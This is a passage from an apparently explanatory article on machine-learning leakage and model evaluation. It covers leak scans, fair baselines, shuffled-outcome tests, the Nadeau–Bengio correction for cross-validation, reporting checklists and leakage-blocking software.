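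A software scan can flag any input that predicts the outcome almost perfectly by itself, but it misses subtler proxies. Korkmaz planted four kinds of leak in simulated data. The scan flagged a slightly noisy copy of the outcome in all 50 runs, but never flagged the other three, which included each person's average outcome. In the cancer data, Korkmaz planted a noisier copy of the outcome and two weaker leaks, which together raised the AUC from 0.717 to 0.810. That copy had an AUC of only 0.77 by itself, well below the scan's threshold of 0.95.

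A second scan tests all the inputs together. It did detect the leaks in the cancer data, but it also flagged clean data in simulations with real signal. A warning is therefore a reason to examine the inputs, but it doesn't prove there is a leak.

### A fair baseline

The baseline should have the same training rows, inputs and number of tuning trials as the new model. A baseline that scores far below those in similar studies may be faulty. In two of the lung cancer studies, for example, logistic regression did barely better than chance. Another bad sign is accuracy lower than you would get by always predicting the most common outcome.

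When the new model also has new inputs, a fair comparison takes four fits instead of two. Suppose the AUCs are as follows:

| | Old inputs | New inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Flexible model | 0.71 | 0.78 |

An article that reported only the first and last of these could claim a gain of 0.08 for the flexible model, even though 0.07 of it comes from the new inputs and only 0.01 from flexibility.

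### Rerunning with shuffled outcomes

Shuffling the outcomes among the rows destroys their relationship with the inputs. If the analyst then repeats the whole procedure, from filling in missing values to computing the final score, the machine-learning model and the baseline should both have an average AUC of about 0.5, and the gap between them should average about zero. An average AUC clearly above 0.5 means that some step gave the model information about the test outcomes.

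Shuffling the outcomes would probably have exposed the imputation error in the civil war studies, because the filled-in values would have depended on the shuffled outcomes too. It would not have exposed the proxies for war, since shuffling also breaks the link between a proxy and the outcome.

If people have several records each, the analyst must shuffle outcomes by person. If the outcomes in a travel diary are shuffled trip by trip, a traveller's drives to and from work usually no longer share an outcome. Memorising one then doesn't help a model predict the other, so a row-wise split appears harmless. One solution is to swap whole sets of outcomes between people with the same number of trips. A random forest would then score above chance on a row-wise split, but not on a split by person.

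Articles sometimes report a p-value from shuffling:

p = (1 + b) / (B + 1)

Here B is the number of shuffled runs and b is how many of them scored at least as high as the real one. If 4 of 999 runs did, p is 0.005. A low p-value shows that the model beat chance in this test, but a model with leakage can also beat chance. Korkmaz ran four versions of the analysis on the cancer data, one with the planted leaks, and all four had a p-value of 0.002.

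The average score of the shuffled runs is more informative, provided the analyst retrained the models on each shuffle. Some analysts save time by comparing the original predictions with shuffled outcomes instead of retraining, which gives an average AUC of about 0.5 whether or not there is a leak.

### Testing on separate data

Testing a model on data from another place or a later year removes most of the inflation from memorising, because that data should contain no copies of the training rows. But the two datasets may overlap, especially if both come from public collections. *Model validation in machine learning* adds that a large model's pretraining data may already include the test cases, which no later split can correct.

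A model that relies on a proxy can also pass this test. If a second hospital records antibiotics the same way as the first, the sepsis model may do well there too.

The analyst should run the finished machine-learning model and the finished baseline on the same new cases, without retuning either, and compare the gap between their scores with the published gap. A lower score on the new data doesn't prove an error, because the new patients may differ from those in the original study.

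### How uncertain the gap is

A fair comparison can still produce a gap by chance. Two models' scores tend to rise and fall together from fold to fold, so the analyst should subtract one from the other in each fold and work with the differences. The usual test divides their mean by its standard error:

t = mean difference / (s / √k)

where s is the standard deviation of the k differences. Suppose ten folds give a mean gap of 0.02 in AUC and a standard deviation of 0.025. Then t is 0.02 / (0.025 / √10) = 2.53. The critical value for ten differences is 2.26, so the gap appears statistically significant.

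That test assumes independent differences, but any two of the ten training sets have eight of their nine folds in common. A few unusual rows can therefore push many of the differences in the same direction. If every pair of differences has correlation r, the true variance of the mean, relative to the usual estimate, is on average

(1 + (k − 1)r) / (1 − r)

With ten folds and a correlation of only 0.1, the true variance is 2.1 times the estimate.

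Nadeau and Bengio proposed a correction in 2003 that adds the ratio of test rows to training rows:

t = mean difference / (s × √(1/k + n_test/n_train))

With ten folds the ratio is 1/9, and t becomes 0.02 / (0.025 × √(1/10 + 1/9)) = 1.74. The gap is no longer significant. The 95% interval, which ran from 0.002 to 0.038, now runs from −0.006 to 0.046.

The correction is approximate, and *Constructing Confidence Intervals for 'the' Generalization Error* (2024), a benchmark of interval methods, calls it heuristic. *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error* (2020) applies it to ten random splits with 90% of the rows for training, where the added term is also 1/9. For ordinary cross-validation with k folds, the correction gives the right variance on average if the correlation is exactly 1/k. *Non-normal Limits and Joint Calibration of Cross-fitted Heterogeneity Tests* (2026) describes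 a different kind of test in which the correlation is lower, so the correction makes the interval too wide. Analysts can't check the correction by estimating the variance from the folds, because Bengio and Grandvalet proved in 2004 that no such estimator is unbiased for every kind of data.

Repeating cross-validation doesn't solve the problem either. *Model validation in machine learning* gives an example with 50 differences that have a mean of 0.025 and a standard deviation of 0.040. The usual test gives t = 4.42 and p < 0.0001, while the corrected test gives t = 1.73 and p = 0.09. More repeats shrink the corrected test's 1/k term towards zero but leave its 1/9 term unchanged, so the standard error can't fall below a third of the standard deviation.

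For more than 1,700 datasets, Roth ran five-fold cross-validation on half of the rows, calculated the usual 95% interval for one model's AUC, and checked whether it contained the AUC on the other half. The interval did so only 55% of the time.

Overlapping training sets are only part of the reason the interval's coverage is too low. The AUC on the other half is also an estimate with its own error, and Roth's multiplier of 1.96 is too small for five scores. By a rough calculation, these two problems alone would reduce coverage from 95% to about 76%.

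In a second comparison, Roth found that intervals using the Nadeau and Bengio correction contained the held-out AUC about 76% of the time, compared with about 87% for the best method, which uses the standard deviation of the folds without dividing it by √k. The 76% is doubtful because Roth reports identical coverage for two versions of the correction whose different critical values should give intervals of different widths. With the usual critical value for five folds, 2.78, the corrected interval would be nearly as wide as the best method's. These figures are for a single model's score, so coverage for a gap between two models may differ.

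A large separate test set avoids the problem of overlapping training sets. For accuracy, the uncertainty in the gap then depends mainly on the cases where only one model is right. If only the new model is right on 60 of 1,000 independent cases, and only the baseline is right on 40, the gap is 2 points, with a standard error of about √(60 + 40) / 1,000, or 1 point. The 95% interval runs from roughly 0 to 4 points. If the test set has several rows per person, the analyst can instead use the bootstrap to resample people rather than rows, recalculating the gap each time.

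### Info sheets and checklists

Kapoor and Narayanan designed a form called a model info sheet, which asks researchers 21 questions about leakage. In their answers, researchers must argue that training and test data stayed separate, that every input is legitimate, and that the test cases match the claim. They say most articles that use machine learning to support a scientific claim make none of these arguments, though some partly address the first.

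Kapoor and Narayanan tried the sheets on the four faulty civil war papers and concluded that they would have detected every leak. That is weak evidence of how well the sheets work in practice, because Kapoor and Narayanan already knew the errors. A stronger test would have researchers fill in the sheets for their own studies and reviewers look for errors they don't know about. The sheets also cover only leakage, so a study with a weak baseline could pass.

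REFORMS is broader, with 32 items agreed on by 19 researchers from several fields. It includes the three arguments about leakage and asks researchers to justify their baselines, explain how they tuned their models, and report uncertainty. In medicine, TRIPOD+AI (2024) is a reporting checklist for prediction models built with regression or machine learning. PROBAST+AI (2025) updates PROBAST, the set of questions that reviewers used to rate clinical studies for risk of bias.

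Kapoor and colleagues' best evidence for the effect of checklists is about code sharing. In 2018, about half of the papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, came with code and data. After the conference introduced a checklist in 2019 that recommended sharing both, the proportion rose to over 75%. Other changes in the field may have contributed, and more sharing doesn't necessarily mean fewer errors. Andaur Navarro and colleagues rated most analyses from 2018 and 2019 at high risk of bias, even though the original TRIPOD checklist dates from 2015. We can't tell whether that checklist helped without knowing how many of the researchers behind those analyses used it.

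Researchers can also fill in a form incorrectly. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that wrong answers may falsely reassure reviewers, though a precise wrong answer is easier to challenge than a missing one. Expertise doesn't always prevent errors either. On Princeton University's page about the project, Narayanan reports several reproducibility failures in his own applied work and says there will probably be more.

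Nobody can verify the answers without the code and data, which are often hard to get. Kapoor and colleagues describe a team that requested the data for 1,792 articles whose authors had promised to share it, and didn't receive it for 93% of them. In another case, two editors spent 13 months trying to reproduce the results of 12 papers for a journal's special issue and succeeded with seven.

### Software that blocks or detects leakage

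Some tools check the analysis code for leaks. Roth describes one by Urban, Subotić and Drobnjaković (2025) that tracks training and test data through a notebook, a common format for analysis code, with a precision of 93%. This means about 7% of its warnings are false, but precision doesn't measure how many leaks the tool misses. Such a tool can detect that an analyst selected inputs before splitting the data, but it would need more than the code to recognise that two rows describe the same patient or that doctors prescribe a drug only after a diagnosis.

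Other software makes some errors harder to make. Korkmaz's R package bioLeak requires the user to choose between keeping all data from the same person, laboratory batch or study together and splitting the data by time. It then fits the preprocessing using only the training data in each fold. Roth proposes software that allows only one final evaluation on each test set, and is developing such a package.

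These protections don't stop a model from using a proxy for the outcome as an input. In one of Korkmaz's examples, with 40 simulated people and three records each, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.54 under a correct split by person. When Korkmaz added each person's average outcome as an input and kept the same split, the AUC rose to 0.92. Korkmaz writes that the package can't prove that an analysis is free of leakage, and that if the data lack a column identifying related rows, no audit can reconstruct that column.
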